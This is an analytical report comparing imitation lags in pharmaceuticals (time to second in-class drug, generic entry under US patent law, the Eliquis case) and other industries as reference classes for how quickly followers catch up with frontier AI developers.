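# Imitation lags in pharmaceuticals and semiconductors as reference classes for frontier AI

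## What is an imitation lag, and why look at other industries for it?

An imitation lag is the time between a leader's introduction of a product or capability and a follower's matching of it. The CT scanner, a machine that builds cross-sectional pictures of the body from X-rays, is a well-known case. The British company EMI brought its scanner to the United States in 1973, and General Electric began taking orders for a rival machine in 1976. By 1978 EMI had lost its lead in market share to another competitor, Technicare, which GE soon overtook. Godfrey Hounsfield of EMI shared a Nobel Prize for the invention in 1979, the same year the collapse of the scanner business forced EMI to accept a rescue by Thorn Electrical Industries. David Teece's *Capturing Value From Technological Innovation* uses the episode to examine why firms so often fail to profit from their inventions.

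GE's lag was about three years if taking orders for a competing scanner counts as matching EMI, and at least five if matching means selling as many machines. Defining a lag therefore requires a leader, a follower and a standard the follower has to meet, and people who quote lags often leave out the standard. The pseudonymous writer scaling01 points out in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* that one AI model can match another at coding and still trail it in other domains or overall.

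### Lag and cost

Imitation cost is what the follower spends to match the leader, often given as a share of what the leader spent. Edwin Mansfield, in *Microeconomics of Technological Innovation*, reports figures for 48 products in chemicals, drugs, electronics and machinery. On average, imitators spent about 65 percent as much as the innovator and took about 70 percent as long. He counts time from when the imitator begins its own research, so he measures the length of the follower's project. A follower that starts late can still have a long lag even if its project is short.

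In Mansfield's sample, products that were expensive to imitate also tended to be slow to imitate. But an imitation can be cheap and still arrive late, as generic drugs do. A generic is a copy of an approved small-molecule drug, and its maker only has to prove that the copy is equivalent to the original. Mansfield notes that if no patent stood in the way, working out a new drug's composition and starting to produce it would often be quick and inexpensive.

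The opposite happens when two firms develop similar drugs side by side. US regulators approved the antibiotic Biaxin on October 31, 1991 and Zithromax, a different molecule in the same class, the following day, according to approval dates collected in *The Economics of Follow-on Drug Research and Development* (DiMasi and Paquette, 2004). Zithromax was a follow-on drug, meaning a chemically distinct one that needed its own clinical trials, so its maker must have started work on it well before Biaxin was approved. The paper concludes that "development races" describe most such pairs better than imitation does. A short lag between two products can therefore mean either that the follower learned fast or that it had already done most of the work when the first product came out.

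### Two ways to read a gap

When the leader keeps moving, the follower's lag can be measured in two ways. The backward-looking gap is how long ago the leader was where the follower is now. The forward-looking gap is how long the follower will need to reach where the leader is now. The two gaps are equal if the follower retraces the leader's path at the leader's old pace, and otherwise they differ.

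Suppose capability is measured by a score. The leader gains 10 points in its first year and 20 points a year after that, while the follower gains 10 points every year.

| Start of year | Leader's score | Follower's score | Backward-looking gap | Forward-looking gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 110 | 100 | 1 year | 1 year |
| 3 | 130 | 110 | 1 year | 2 years |
| 4 | 150 | 120 | 1.5 years | 3 years |
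| 5 | 170 | 130 | 2 years | 4 years |

At the start of year 3, the leader has been running at its new speed for a full year, but the backward-looking gap has not changed. Someone watching only that number would conclude that the follower was not falling further behind. The follower needs two years to get from 110 to 130, but the backward-looking column shows this only at the start of year 5, when the follower reaches 130. If the follower is the one accelerating, the backward-looking gap instead overstates the time it will need.

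Most published figures are backward-looking because an observer can calculate them from release dates, whereas a forward-looking gap requires a forecast of the follower's pace. The LessWrong post *How far behind are open models?* gives an example. OpenAI released o1-preview, an early model that reasoned at length before answering, in September 2024. The Chinese firm DeepSeek matched it on one benchmark threshold 4.3 months later with R1, a model whose trained parameters anyone can download. The post assigns the 4.3 months to R1's release date in January 2025, not to September 2024, which makes it a backward-looking gap. By the same rule, a new model can close a ten-month gap on one benchmark without itself being ten months behind the frontier.

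### What holds a follower back

Three common explanations for delay are regulation, the capital a follower has to invest, and know-how that is hard to write down.

Regulation is most visible in medicine. A drug firm patents its molecule, tests it in patients for years and may sell it only after an agency such as the US Food and Drug Administration approves it. Followers need the same approval, and those that copy the molecule must also wait for the patent to expire. Patents give much less protection outside medicine. *Appropriating the Returns from Industrial Research and Development* (Levin, Klevorick and colleagues, 1987) surveyed 650 research managers. Among the eighteen industries with the most replies, drugs were the only one in which a majority rated product patents above every other way of protecting a new product. The managers estimated that a patent added 40 percentage points to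 the cost of imitating a drug, and between 7 and 15 points for a major product in electronics. Patents probably protect drugs better because a court can easily check whether two molecules are identical, whereas two complicated machines can do the same job in arguably different ways.

Capital matters most where production needs expensive, specialised factories and equipment. Semiconductor chips are the usual example. Makers of memory chips, which store data, and logic chips, which compute, print circuits onto silicon wafers in factories that cost billions of dollars before the first sale. A follower with perfect blueprints would still have to finance, build and equip a factory. It would also be taking a risk, because a chip factory has little value for any other purpose if the product fails.

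Tacit knowledge is know-how that people and organisations have not written down, or could not. It spreads slowly because, as Teece observes, those who have it generally need to demonstrate it to others. His example is petrochemicals, where many processes depend on a proprietary catalyst. A customer who broke its contract and analysed the catalyst would learn its structure but not how to make it. In about one in seven of the cases in Mansfield's sample, imitating a product cost at least as much as inventing it, and tacit knowledge accounts for many of these cases.

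These causes overlap. Followers in pharmaceuticals also have to pay for plants, and followers in semiconductors also face legal obstacles. A follower can work on several obstacles at once, so the lag depends on the one that takes longest to clear, which differs from industry to industry.

Teece classifies the obstacles differently, by how they affect who profits from an innovation. Appropriability is how well an innovator can keep imitators from taking the returns from its innovation. It is tight when the law protects the idea or the technology is hard to copy, as with the formula for Coca-Cola syrup. It is loose when neither is true, as with the simplex algorithm, a mathematical method for solving planning problems that anyone who has read it can use. Complementary assets are what a firm needs besides the idea to profit from it, such as factories, a sales force and people to repair the machines.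 Some are generic, such as most of the equipment in a running-shoe factory, and a newcomer can buy or rent them. Others are specialised to the innovation, which gives an advantage to whoever already owns them.

EMI had loose appropriability, since competitors could take a scanner apart and copy its essential features. It also lacked the specialised assets. Hospitals needed training and servicing for a machine far more sophisticated than anything they were used to, and EMI could not provide enough of either, while GE and Technicare already sold and maintained medical equipment. Teece's cases show that the lag and the profit are different things, but not how often innovators lose, because he picked them to illustrate a framework. EMI had around three years before GE was taking orders and did not use them to build a service network. A leader with the right assets can profit from a much shorter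 head start, and Levin and colleagues found hardly any correlation between how long a product takes to copy and how useful managers in the industry consider lead time.

### A century of shrinking lags

*First-Mover Advantage and the Speed of Competitive Entry, 1887-1986* (Agarwal and Gort, 2001) contains the longest record of imitation lags. For 46 major product innovations in the United States, Agarwal and Gort measured the time between each product's commercial introduction and the start of entry by later competitors. The average fell from almost 33 years around 1900 to 3.4 years for innovations introduced between 1967 and 1986.

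Agarwal and Gort attribute most of the fall to shrinking absolute cost advantages, which are anything that lets the first firm produce more cheaply than a newcomer of the same size. DiMasi and Paquette, summarising the study, list four causes: skilled workers changed employers more often, scientific and technical information spread faster, foreign firms joined the pool of possible entrants, and markets expanded. Looser regulation is not on the list. The first two causes concern know-how, and tacit know-how spreads mainly through workers who change jobs. Larger markets make entry more attractive because the capital is easier to recover.

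The averages behind this striking trend are rough, because 46 products spread over a century leave few cases in any one period. The interval also ends when any competitor enters, even with an inferior product, so the time until a competitor matched the original was presumably longer. And an average across industries can hide industries that moved differently, which is the reason DiMasi and Paquette give for studying drugs separately.

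### Why anyone wants a number for AI

Frontier AI models are the most capable general-purpose AI systems of their day. If the leading developer or country slowed down, for safety testing or under an agreement, how long would it stay ahead? A government that expects rivals to catch up in three months will judge a six-month pause very differently from one that expects them to take three years.

Formal models of AI races need a number for the imitation lag as an input. In *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026), an economic model of an international pause, the follower starts six months behind. Each month it gains a fixed amount, *a*, from its own research and closes a fixed share, *δ*, of the remaining gap by borrowing the leader's discoveries. When the leader halts, the gap narrows and the follower has less and less left to borrow. In the version of the model with constant speeds, the follower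 catches a halted leader in ln(1 + *u*)/*δ* months, where *u* is the ratio of borrowed progress to own research at the moment of the halt. A follower that had been keeping pace six months behind can therefore need twelve months to catch up. In the constant-speed version, it would reach the point where the leader halted sooner if the leader had carried on, because it would have had more to borrow.

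Gan takes the six-month lag and the twelve-month catch-up time from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and calculates from them that the follower must be borrowing about 80 percent of its progress. With the same catch-up time, the figure would be 94 percent for a four-month lag and 58 percent for an eight-month lag. The catch-up time also depends on more than the lag. In the full model, a follower that is six months behind but has as much computing power as the leader catches up in 4.4 months instead of twelve.

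The conclusions depend on these inputs. In Gan's main example, both countries have reason to keep to a pause only while the follower would need more than about 6.9 months to catch up. Computing power continues to grow during the pause, so the catch-up time shrinks, and it falls below that threshold in month 19. The date is less precise than it looks because, as Gan acknowledges, the two starting figures are judgments borrowed from a scenario for illustration, not estimates from data.

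Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, has estimated that the best downloadable models trail the best models of any kind by three months on average. But direct measurements of AI cover only a few years, and the question is usually about a future in which the leader, the followers or the rules have changed. This is why people look at other industries. A reference class is a set of past cases used to estimate an unknown quantity in a new case. Insurers use this method when they price a policy by looking at what happened to similar customers.

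Deciding which cases are similar to AI is hard, because AI belongs to many classes. A fifty-year-old smoker who runs marathons likewise belongs with both smokers and runners, and the two groups have different life expectancies. For major American product innovations, the lag is 33 years or 3.4 years, depending on the period. For CT scanners, it is three years. The ulcer drug Tagamet was alone in its class for 5.8 years before Zantac arrived, while Biaxin was alone in its class for one day. All of these lags are real, but we can't tell from the figures alone which one to apply to AI.

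A more defensible way to use the past is to compare what causes lags. Drugs and chips are useful for this because both have decades of introductions with known dates, and followers face different obstacles in each. Law is a large part of what delays copies of drugs, while patents add little to the cost of copying in electronics, and a chip maker's followers need plant and know-how. The length of a lag in either industry is some evidence about AI if the obstacle that produced it is also present in AI, and close to worthless if it isn't. This does not entirely remove the weakness, since choosing a class by its causes requires already having a view about what holds followers back in AI, which is a large part of what people hoped to learn from the comparison.

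## How long is the first drug in a class alone on the market?

A first-in-class drug is the first approved drug that works by a given mechanism. It has no direct rival until regulators approve a follow-on drug in the same class. The time to second entrant is the interval between the two approvals. It excludes generic copies of the first drug, which follow a separate legal timetable.

Most of what researchers know about how long the first drug in a class is alone on the US market comes from one group, the Tufts Center for the Study of Drug Development. In its studies, the median was about ten years for classes that opened in the 1970s and between one and five years for classes that opened after 1995. The interval shrank, but probably by much less than the difference between those figures. It is also a poor measure of how long it takes to copy a drug.

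### Seventy-two classes

DiMasi and Paquette carried out the most detailed of the Tufts studies. They put two drugs in the same class if they had a similar chemical structure or acted on the body in the same way, and doctors used them mainly for the same conditions. The sample included classes whose first drug was approved between 1960 and 1998 and that had a second drug by the end of 2003. After they dropped a few classes in which one company sold every drug, 72 classes with 235 follow-on drugs remained. The median class had three drugs and the largest had 16.

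The first drug in a class can be alone on the market for a few months or for more than a decade. US regulators approved Inderal, the first beta-blocker, in November 1967, and its first competitor, Lopressor, 10.7 years later. They approved Prozac, the first of the antidepressants known as SSRIs, in December 1987, and it was alone for four years until Zoloft. The painkiller Celebrex was alone for less than five months before Vioxx.

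DiMasi and Paquette report that the first drug in a class was alone on the market for a median of 10.2 years in classes that opened in the 1970s and 1.2 years in those that opened in 1995–98. The means are 8.2 and 1.8 years. The other rows in this table are calculated from their list of approval dates.

| First drug approved | Classes | Median gap (years) | Mean gap (years) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1960s | 9 | 7.2 | 7.2 |
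| 1970s (without two outliers) | 9 | 10.2 | 8.2 |
| 1980–84 | 5 | 7.2 | 5.9 |
| 1985–89 | 14 | 4.1 | 5.1 |
| 1990–94 | 15 | 3.0 | 2.8 |
| 1995–98 | 18 | 1.2 | 1.8 |

The fall begins only after the 1970s, and some of the rows are based on very few classes. DiMasi and Paquette also fitted a straight line to the length of the gap against the year the class opened. With the 1960s included, the gap shrinks by 2.2 years per decade. Starting from 1970, it shrinks by 3.6 years per decade. The second line fits better, but the year of opening still accounts for only 36 percent of the variation between classes.

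The steeper line reaches zero in 2001. A gap can't be negative, because the first drug approved is by definition the first in its class. The trend therefore had to flatten soon after the study ended, whatever its cause.

The median wait between the first follow-on drug and the second also fell, from 4.2 years in classes from the 1970s to 1.7 years in classes from the 1990s.

DiMasi and Paquette suggest several causes. Advances in basic biology gave many firms the same leads at about the same time, and firms shifted from screening compounds at random to designing them for a known target. Wider insurance coverage enlarged the market. A 1984 law that made generic entry easier gave firms a reason to hurry, since cheap copies of one drug in a class also take sales from the others. These are reasonable guesses, but the regression can't separate their effects because its only explanatory variable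 is the year.

### The classes that are missing

The 1970s mean and median in the table exclude two outliers. The breast cancer drug Nolvadex was alone in its class for 19.4 years, and the antibiotic Rifadin for 21.6. Including them raises the mean to 10.5 years and barely changes the median, so leaving them out makes the later fall look smaller, if anything.

Right-censoring, which happens when a study ends before some of the events it is counting have occurred, is a bigger problem. A class that opened in 1971 had more than thirty years to acquire a second drug before DiMasi and Paquette stopped looking, while a class that opened at the end of 1998 had five. If the later class took six years to get its second drug, it is missing from the sample instead of being counted as a class with a long gap.

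The length of follow-up could account for more than half of the apparent fall in the median gap, from 10.2 years for classes from the 1970s to 1.2 years for those from 1995–98. Seven of the eleven 1970s classes had gaps of more than ten years. None of those seven would have made the list if they had opened in 1995–98, because even a class that opened in January 1995 had only nine years of follow-up. Applying a nine-year limit to the 1970s leaves four classes with a median gap of 4.5 years, which reduces the fall to 3.3 years. However, four classes are too few for a reliable estimate, and slow classes may really have become rarer by the 1990s.

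DiMasi and Paquette saw the problem and argued that it was minor. Some drugs approved in 1995–98 still had no follower, so they searched databases of experimental drugs for similar ones. Only five of those approved drugs had a similar one in clinical trials, and three of the five were for rare diseases. They also argued that a firm has little reason to start developing a follower late, because generics arrive once the first drug's patent runs out, on average 11 or 12 years after approval.

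This reply is fair, but the search could find only competitors that had already reached clinical trials. Some followers take much longer, including two drugs whose pairings with their predecessors are not on DiMasi and Paquette's list. According to *New drugs and their performance 10 years after approval*, the gout drug febuxostat arrived nearly 50 years after allopurinol, the previous drug in its class, and pregabalin, for epilepsy and nerve pain, came nine years after gabapentin.

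Counting only the gaps of under a year gives better evidence for the trend. Every class in the study had at least five years of follow-up, so a gap that short would show up no matter when the class opened. The list contains one from the 1960s, one from the 1970s, three from the 1980s, three from 1990–94 and nine from 1995–98, and censoring can't produce that increase. More classes opened in the 1990s than before, which explains part of it, but a much larger share of the later classes also had a follower within a year.

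The medians also depend on how a class is defined. DiMasi and Paquette treat each of the three generations of quinolone antibiotics as a class, with gaps of 11.3, 1.0 and 0.9 years. Treating all quinolones as one class would leave only the first gap. Removing just the third generation raises the 1995–98 median from 1.2 years to 1.6, because there are so few classes and their gaps are widely spaced near the median. Treating the first two generations of cephalosporins, another family of antibiotics, as one class would lower the 1970s median from 10.2 years to 8.0.

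A class definition can also be too narrow to capture the competition that firms face. Drugs from different classes often treat the same disease, as DiMasi and Paquette acknowledge, so a drug that is alone in its class can still have many competitors.

### Why the later figures are higher

The Tufts group has updated its estimates several times. Tufts CSDD (2009), an early summary of work that DiMasi and Laura Faden published in 2011, gave a median time alone on the market of 2.5 years for classes that opened in 2000–03. A later study covered 108 drugs in 40 classes that opened between 1998 and 2011. The trade magazine Applied Clinical Trials reports that the median was 4.7 years for classes from 1998–2004 and 2.3 years for those from 2005–11. A quarter of the second entrants won approval within six months of the first. The journal version, *Competitive Development in Pharmacologic Classes*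 (DiMasi and Chakravarthy, 2016), covers 43 classes and gives a single median of 2.7 years.

These figures do not form a plausible trend. If they did, the gap would have fallen to 1.2 years in the late 1990s, roughly quadrupled within a few years, and then halved. Drugs take 10 to 15 years to develop, so it is hard to see what could have changed the gap so quickly across the whole industry.

Follow-up time explains much of the difference between the medians. *Competition Quickly Follows First-In-Class Approvals* (Mezher, 2015) reports that the study of 1998–2011 counted drugs that were on the market by 2014. The table compares the median for each group of classes with the time available for a second drug to reach the market.

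| Classes opened | Source | Median gap (years) | Follow-up (years, approximate) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1970s | DiMasi and Paquette | 10.2 | 24–34 |
| 1995–98 | DiMasi and Paquette | 1.2 | 5–9 |
| 2000–03 | Tufts CSDD | 2.5 | 6–10 at most |
| 1998–2004 | Applied Clinical Trials | 4.7 | 10–17 |
| 2005–11 | Applied Clinical Trials | 2.3 | 3–10 |

The three groups with short follow-up have medians of 1.2 to 2.5 years, while the two with long follow-up have medians of 4.7 and 10.2. The clearest comparison is between 2000–03, with a median of 2.5 years, and 1998–2004, with a median of 4.7, because the first period falls within the second. The later study had about five more years for slow followers to appear, and each one that did would have added a class with a long gap.

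Differences between the samples probably explain part of the discrepancy, along with follow-up. The six classes on the 2004 list that opened in 1998 had a median gap of about one year, and only Viagra went more than three years without a competitor. For the median of 1998–2004 to reach 4.7 years, competitors must have arrived far more slowly in the classes that opened over the next six years, or the researchers must have drawn up the list differently.

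Even the figure for the 1960s has changed. The dates in DiMasi and Paquette's list give a mean gap of 7.2 years for that decade, but *Follow-on Drug Competition Intensifying*, a short Applied Clinical Trials item on the Tufts update, gives nine. An old class could have entered the data with a very long gap because its second drug came out after 2003, or the class boundaries could have changed.

The decline between the 1970s and the 1990s holds despite these problems, although its size is uncertain. The apparent halving between 1998–2004 and 2005–11 is much weaker evidence of a decline, because there was less time for long gaps to appear in the later classes. Two to three years is a reasonable central estimate for a class that gets a second drug within about a decade. The estimate for all new classes would be higher, because some first drugs never get a follower and these studies all leave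 them out. Researchers in other fields usually handle such cases with survival analysis, which would count a class without a follower as having waited at least until the study ended. Using it here would make the decades far easier to compare.

### A race that begins before approval

Suppose firm A starts work on a new mechanism in January 2000 and needs 11 years to win approval. Firm B starts a year later and needs 12 years. A's drug comes out in January 2011 and B's in January 2013, so the time to second entrant is two years. One of the two years comes from B's later start and the other from its slower development:

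gap = (B's start − A's start) + (B's development time − A's development time)

The gap between the two approval dates doesn't measure how long either firm spent in development, which was a decade or more. B took twelve years to develop its drug, but someone who saw only the approval dates might conclude that a competent firm can match a new drug in two. If B had waited for A's approval before starting, and still needed twelve years, its drug would have come out in 2023.

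A small delay would also have reversed the order. If A had run into trouble and taken 14 years, B would have had the first-in-class drug in 2013 and A the follow-on in 2014, even though A started first.

In recent decades, most follow-on drugs were already in development when regulators approved the first drug in the class. DiMasi and Paquette collected development histories for as many follow-on drugs as they could. In classes that opened in 1995–98, firms had tested 96 percent of the follow-on drugs in people before the first drug was approved, and two thirds had begun phase III, the last and largest stage of trials before approval. For classes that opened in the 1960s, the figures were 17 percent and 3 percent. Firms once normally produced follow-on drugs by copying an approved drug, but by the 1990s this was rare in the sample.

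The later work's results for 2005–11 are similar. According to Mezher, when the first drug in each of those classes was approved, 90 percent of the follow-on drugs had at least reached phase I, the first stage of human trials, and 57 percent had reached phase III. For the whole period from 1998 to 2011, the figures are 66 and 42 percent.

Censoring also affects these figures. *Timelines of translational science* reports that follow-on drugs approved between 2010 and 2014 spent an average of 8.9 years in clinical trials. A class that opened in 2011 had only three years to gain a second drug before the Tufts study ended. Any second drug approved in that time was almost certainly in trials by 2011, because three years is too short to complete them. Firms that began only after seeing the first approval would still have been at work in 2014, so the study would not have counted them. The percentages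 for the whole period are probably lower at least in part because late starters in the older classes had more time to finish.

So the high percentages do not prove that firms have stopped copying approved drugs. But the same arithmetic strengthens the case for a race when the gap is short, because a gap of two or three years almost always means that the second firm was well into development before the first one finished.

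The evidence is more mixed on whether the second firm got the idea from the first. By the time a drug is approved, its patent and early trial results have often been public for years, and a rival may have read both. *Nearly All Later Entrants to Drug Classes Were in Clinical Testing* (Applied Clinical Trials, 2015) reports that every follow-on drug in the 1998–2011 study had a patent application somewhere in the world before the first approval in its class. The follow-on drugs therefore weren't copied from a drug already on sale, but they could have been copied from one still in trials.

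The order of patent filings helps show whether follow-on drugs were imitations. About half of the follow-on drugs in the Tufts CSDD study had a patent filing before the first-in-class drug did. Since the early 1990s, nearly one in three follow-on drugs also entered clinical testing before the drug that beat it to market. These drugs can hardly have been imitations of the winner's patent or trials. The other half could be either parallel inventions or the work of fast followers, firms that start on a new mechanism soon after another firm has shown that it is promising. The timing can therefore be described as a race, but it does not prove that the firms worked independently.

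The distinction matters in an old argument about "me-too" drugs. Critics say that firms waste money on near-copies of successful medicines, and some have proposed that regulators approve a follow-on drug only if it improves on what is already available. DiMasi and Paquette reply that a firm starting development can't know whether its drug will be the first or the third. Under the proposed rule, a company halfway through its trials could suddenly have to prove that its drug beats one that reached the market after it started. They also note that the Food and Drug Administration gave about a third of follow-on drugs a priority rating, which it reserves for drugs that look like an advance on existing treatment. In 57 percent of the classes, at least one follow-on drug received that rating.

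This conclusion suits the drug industry, and the Tufts center receives unrestricted grants from pharmaceutical companies and their suppliers. The center says sponsors have no direct influence on its research agenda and no direct access to its databases. Readers can easily check the approval dates, and can redraw the class boundaries if they disagree with them. The development histories are harder to verify because they come partly from the center's own databases and from commercial ones. But trials take so long that the public approval dates alone show that a competitor approved two years after the first drug must have started early.

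### Classes opened since 2011

No published study seems to give a comparable median for classes that opened after 2011. Several recent reports give figures that look comparable but measure something else.

L.E.K. Consulting's 2025 report *When Is It Too Late?* examines 189 later entrants that the FDA approved between 2012 and 2023. Only 28 of them came out within two years of the first drug in their class. This looks slower than the Tufts median of 2.3 years, at least partly because L.E.K. counts third, fourth and fifth entrants as well as second ones. Many of the 189 must also have joined classes that opened before 2012.

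Other industry figures suggest faster entry. *Is the launch environment really more competitive now?*, a pharmaphorum article by an analyst at the health data company IQVIA, compares the best-selling classes of different periods. New drugs joined the leading classes of 1997–2005 at a rate of about one every three years. In the leading classes of 2015–21, which include hepatitis C antivirals and the PD-1 cancer drugs, the rate was almost one a year. But IQVIA chose only five classes per period, based on their sales, and large markets attract competitors. The rate is also a poor measure of how long the first drug was alone, because it covers all the drugs that joined a class over up to 16 years.

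McKinsey's *Charting the path to patients* describes launch gaps for three important cancer targets as having "shrunk" from 6.3 years to 2.4. The 6.3 years is the gap between the first and second drugs in a class, and the 2.4 years is the gap between the second and third. These figures don't show that newer classes get their second drug sooner than older ones did.

McKinsey's figures on crowding are more relevant. In 2000, 16 percent of the drugs in the pipelines of the ten largest companies shared their target with at least five other drugs. By 2020 the share was 68 percent. When more firms work on the same target at the same time, the gap between the first two to finish should usually be shorter. The typical gap has therefore probably not grown since 2011, but crowding is only indirect evidence, and many of those drugs will fail.

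A proper update could start from an existing set of drugs. Craven (2025), in *Study*, reports that Jihye Han and Aaron Kesselheim identified 186 first-in-class drugs that the FDA approved between 2013 and 2023. They compared how American and European regulators reviewed the drugs but did not measure when competitors arrived. The update could add the date of the next approval in each class and, this time, keep the classes that have no second drug yet. The newest of these classes have had less than four years to get one.

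## How do regulators decide when generic drugs arrive and what they cost?

Most small-molecule drugs are easy to copy. The patent discloses the structure, a chemist can check it against a tablet from any pharmacy, and many firms can make the compound. Yet the first copy usually takes much longer to arrive than the second drug in a class. *Continuing trends in U.S. brand-name and generic drug competition* (Grabowski, Long and colleagues, 2021) covers 356 drugs whose first American generic launched between 1995 and 2019. For drugs whose first generic launched in 2017–19, that launch came an average of 14.1 years after the original's.

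The law imposes most of that wait. Patents and data protection determine when a copy may go on sale, and the approval rules determine how much its maker has to spend. American regulators do not set the price of a generic, but the price depends heavily on how many competitors they have approved.

### The American route

Until 1984, a firm that wanted to sell a generic generally had to repeat many of the original firm's clinical trials. That year, the Hatch-Waxman Act created the abbreviated new drug application, which lets a generic firm rely on the original evidence of safety and efficacy. The firm has to show only that its product has the same active ingredient as the original drug and is bioequivalent to it.

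Two products are bioequivalent if they deliver the drug into the blood at about the same rate and to about the same extent. In a typical study, a few dozen healthy volunteers take both products at different times, and researchers compare the peak concentration in the blood and the total exposure over time. For both measures, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) usually requires the 90 percent confidence interval for the ratio of the two products' averages to lie entirely between 80 and 125 percent. A copy that delivered 20 percent too little would therefore almost never pass.

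The act also lets generic firms do this work before the patents expire (Grabowski, Long and colleagues, 2016, *Updated trends in US brand-name and generic drug competition*). Development can then overlap with the legal wait.

Part of the wait comes from data exclusivity. After approving a new drug, the FDA must wait five years before accepting a generic application that relies on the original firm's data, or four years if the applicant challenges a patent. This protection doesn't depend on patents, and Darrow and Mai (2022) note that some drugs have reached the market without listing any. A rival could legally run its own full trials in the meantime, but Kimball, Ragavan and Vegas observe in *Reconsidering the Rationale for the Duration of Data Exclusivity* that very few generic firms would choose to pay for them.

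Patents usually last longer than data exclusivity. A patent expires 20 years after its filing date, but the drug spends many of those years in development. The 1984 act therefore lets the firm extend one patent per drug by up to five years, as long as the extended patent lasts no more than fourteen years after approval. A drug approved ten years after filing, for example, has ten years of protection left and can gain up to four more. Any drug approved between six and eleven years after filing can reach the fourteen-year limit if it qualifies for a long enough extension.

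The original firm must list its patents in an FDA publication called the Orange Book. A generic applicant then makes one of four statements about each listed patent: that the file contains no patent information, that the patent has expired, that the applicant will wait for it to expire, or that it is invalid, unenforceable or not infringed. Lawyers call the last statement a Paragraph IV challenge.

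When a generic applicant challenges a patent, the FDA has 60 days to decide whether the application is complete enough to review, and the applicant then has 20 days to notify the patent holder, according to Bloomberg Law (2024). The holder has 45 days to sue. The law treats the application itself as an "artificial" infringement so that the dispute can begin before any generic is on sale.

If the patent holder sues in time, the FDA generally cannot give final approval for 30 months unless the patent expires or a court rules for the generic firm sooner. If the case is still open after 30 months, the FDA may approve the copy and the firm can launch "at risk", as the Congressional Research Service describes, though it may owe damages if it later loses. According to *Patent and Marketing Exclusivities 101 for Drug Developers*, the stay can delay approval until seven and a half years after the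 original drug's approval if the challenge is filed as early as the law allows.

Challenging a patent in court is expensive, and one firm's victory helps all its competitors. To make a challenge worthwhile, US law gives the first challenger 180 days in which the FDA approves no other generic applicant's copy. Firms that file on the same day share this period. South Korea offers nine months and China twelve, according to *Characteristics and outcomes of the drug patent linkage system in China*.

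The reward can also delay generics. The 180 days begin only when the first challenger starts selling, and a report by the U.S. House of Representatives describes challengers that put off seeking final approval, which kept other generics out. Some original firms have paid challengers to drop a case and stay off the market (pay-for-delay). Others move patients to a slightly different version of the drug with newer patents shortly before the old one loses protection. The Petrie-Flom Center (2020) describes both tactics.

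### Eliquis, year by year

The blood thinner apixaban, which Bristol-Myers Squibb and Pfizer sell as Eliquis, has gone through nearly every step of this procedure.

| Date | Event | Years since approval |
|---|---|---|
| December 28, 2012 | The FDA approves Eliquis | 0 |
| December 28, 2016 | Generic firms file 25 applications | 4.0 |
| July 2019 | The FDA finds Mylan's copy equivalent but withholds final approval | 6.5 |
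| December 23, 2019 | The FDA gives the first final approvals | 7.0 |
| September 2021 | An appeals court upholds two Eliquis patents | 8.7 |
| April 1, 2028 | Expected date of the first American generic | 15.3 |

The 25 applications, which appear in the FDA's *Paragraph IV Certifications List* (2026), all arrived on the first day the law allowed. The FDA sent Mylan's back for more work in October 2017 but had no scientific objections left by July 2019. Its *ANDA Tentative Approval* letter to Mylan says the copy is safe, effective and equivalent to Eliquis, and gives a patent as the only reason for withholding final approval.

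Eliquis had three listed patents, due to expire in December 2019, November 2026 and February 2031. Mylan had promised to wait for the first to expire and had challenged the other two. The day after the first patent expired, the FDA gave final approval to generics from Mylan and Micro Labs. By then both firms had settled with Bristol-Myers Squibb, and neither could launch. At the time, Bristol-Myers Squibb expected to keep its monopoly until 2026, according to Citeline's *First US Eliquis Generics Face Six-Year Wait*.

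Three other challengers lost at trial, and Citeline's *ANDA Filers Lose Again On Eliquis Patents With Monopoly Set For 2028* reports that they lost again on appeal. The expected launch date of April 2028 falls between the expiry dates of the two patents they challenged.

If the first generic arrives on that date, 8.8 of the 15.3 years will have passed after the FDA found that a copy worked. The other 6.5 years don't measure how hard apixaban is to copy either, because the FDA could not accept any generic application in the first four. In Britain, Teva launched a generic soon after a court ruled the corresponding patent invalid, according to Citeline's *Teva Introduces First Eliquis Rival In UK*.

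### Why the average has hardly moved

Eliquis is a slow case, but not an extreme one. The two studies by Grabowski and colleagues show how challenges and waiting times have changed. The figures on challenges are three-year moving averages.

| First generic entry | Drugs that faced a challenge | Launch to first challenge (years) | Launch to first generic (years) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1995 | 9% | 18.7 | 13.5 (1995–96) |
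| 2014 | 76% | 5.9 | 13.6 (2013–14) |
| 2019 | 81% | 6.3 | 14.1 (2017–19) |

Challenges went from rare to routine, yet the average wait for a generic stayed about the same. The fall in the time to first challenge is partly an artefact, because the few challenged drugs in the 1995 row had typically launched in the mid-1970s or earlier, before Paragraph IV existed. But the rise in the share of drugs challenged is too large to dismiss, and one might have expected it to make generics arrive sooner.

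One possible reason is that many challengers settle or lose, as they did with Eliquis. Original firms may also have obtained more patents, which would have lengthened the wait if nobody had challenged them. *Estimating Costs of Market Exclusivity Extensions For 4 Top-Selling Prescription Drugs* gives examples of drugs that still had no generic competitors after their key patent expired, including Celebrex and the cancer drug Gleevec. The averages can't show how long the wait would have been without challenges.

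Waiting times became more uniform, which fits the idea that law sets a common limit. Their standard deviation fell from 6.9 years among drugs with a first generic in 1995–96 to 3.6 years among those with a first generic in 2009–10. The fourteen-year ceiling on extended patents would produce this narrowing, but so would the gradual disappearance from the sample of drugs launched before 1984, so the evidence is suggestive at best.

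Larger markets attract more imitators, but generics of best-selling drugs arrive only about a year sooner than average. In 2017–19, drugs with sales of more than $250 million in the year before generic entry had been on the market for an average of 13.0 years when generics arrived. They faced an average of 8.9 challengers each, compared with 6.8 for all drugs. In 2019, 93 percent of them had faced a challenge, on average six years after launch.

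All these averages leave out drugs that have never had a generic, so the wait for a generic of a typical new drug must be longer. But Grabowski and colleagues group drugs by the year the generic arrived, which avoids the follow-up problem in the Tufts studies.

There is also a conflict of interest. Several of the researchers worked for the consultancy Analysis Group, and the drug industry's trade association funded earlier work by Henry Grabowski that supported long exclusivity for biological drugs. But other data give a similar result. *Market Exclusivity Length for Drugs with New Generic or Biosimilar Competition, 2012-2018* (2020) reports a median market exclusivity of 14.4 years for 264 small-molecule drugs.

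### Sales and prices after the copy arrives

Original drugs lose customers quickly once generics arrive. In 2017–19, they kept an average of 23 percent of unit sales a year after the first generic arrived, and the larger sellers kept 18 percent. In 2013–14, those figures were even lower, at 12 and 7 percent.

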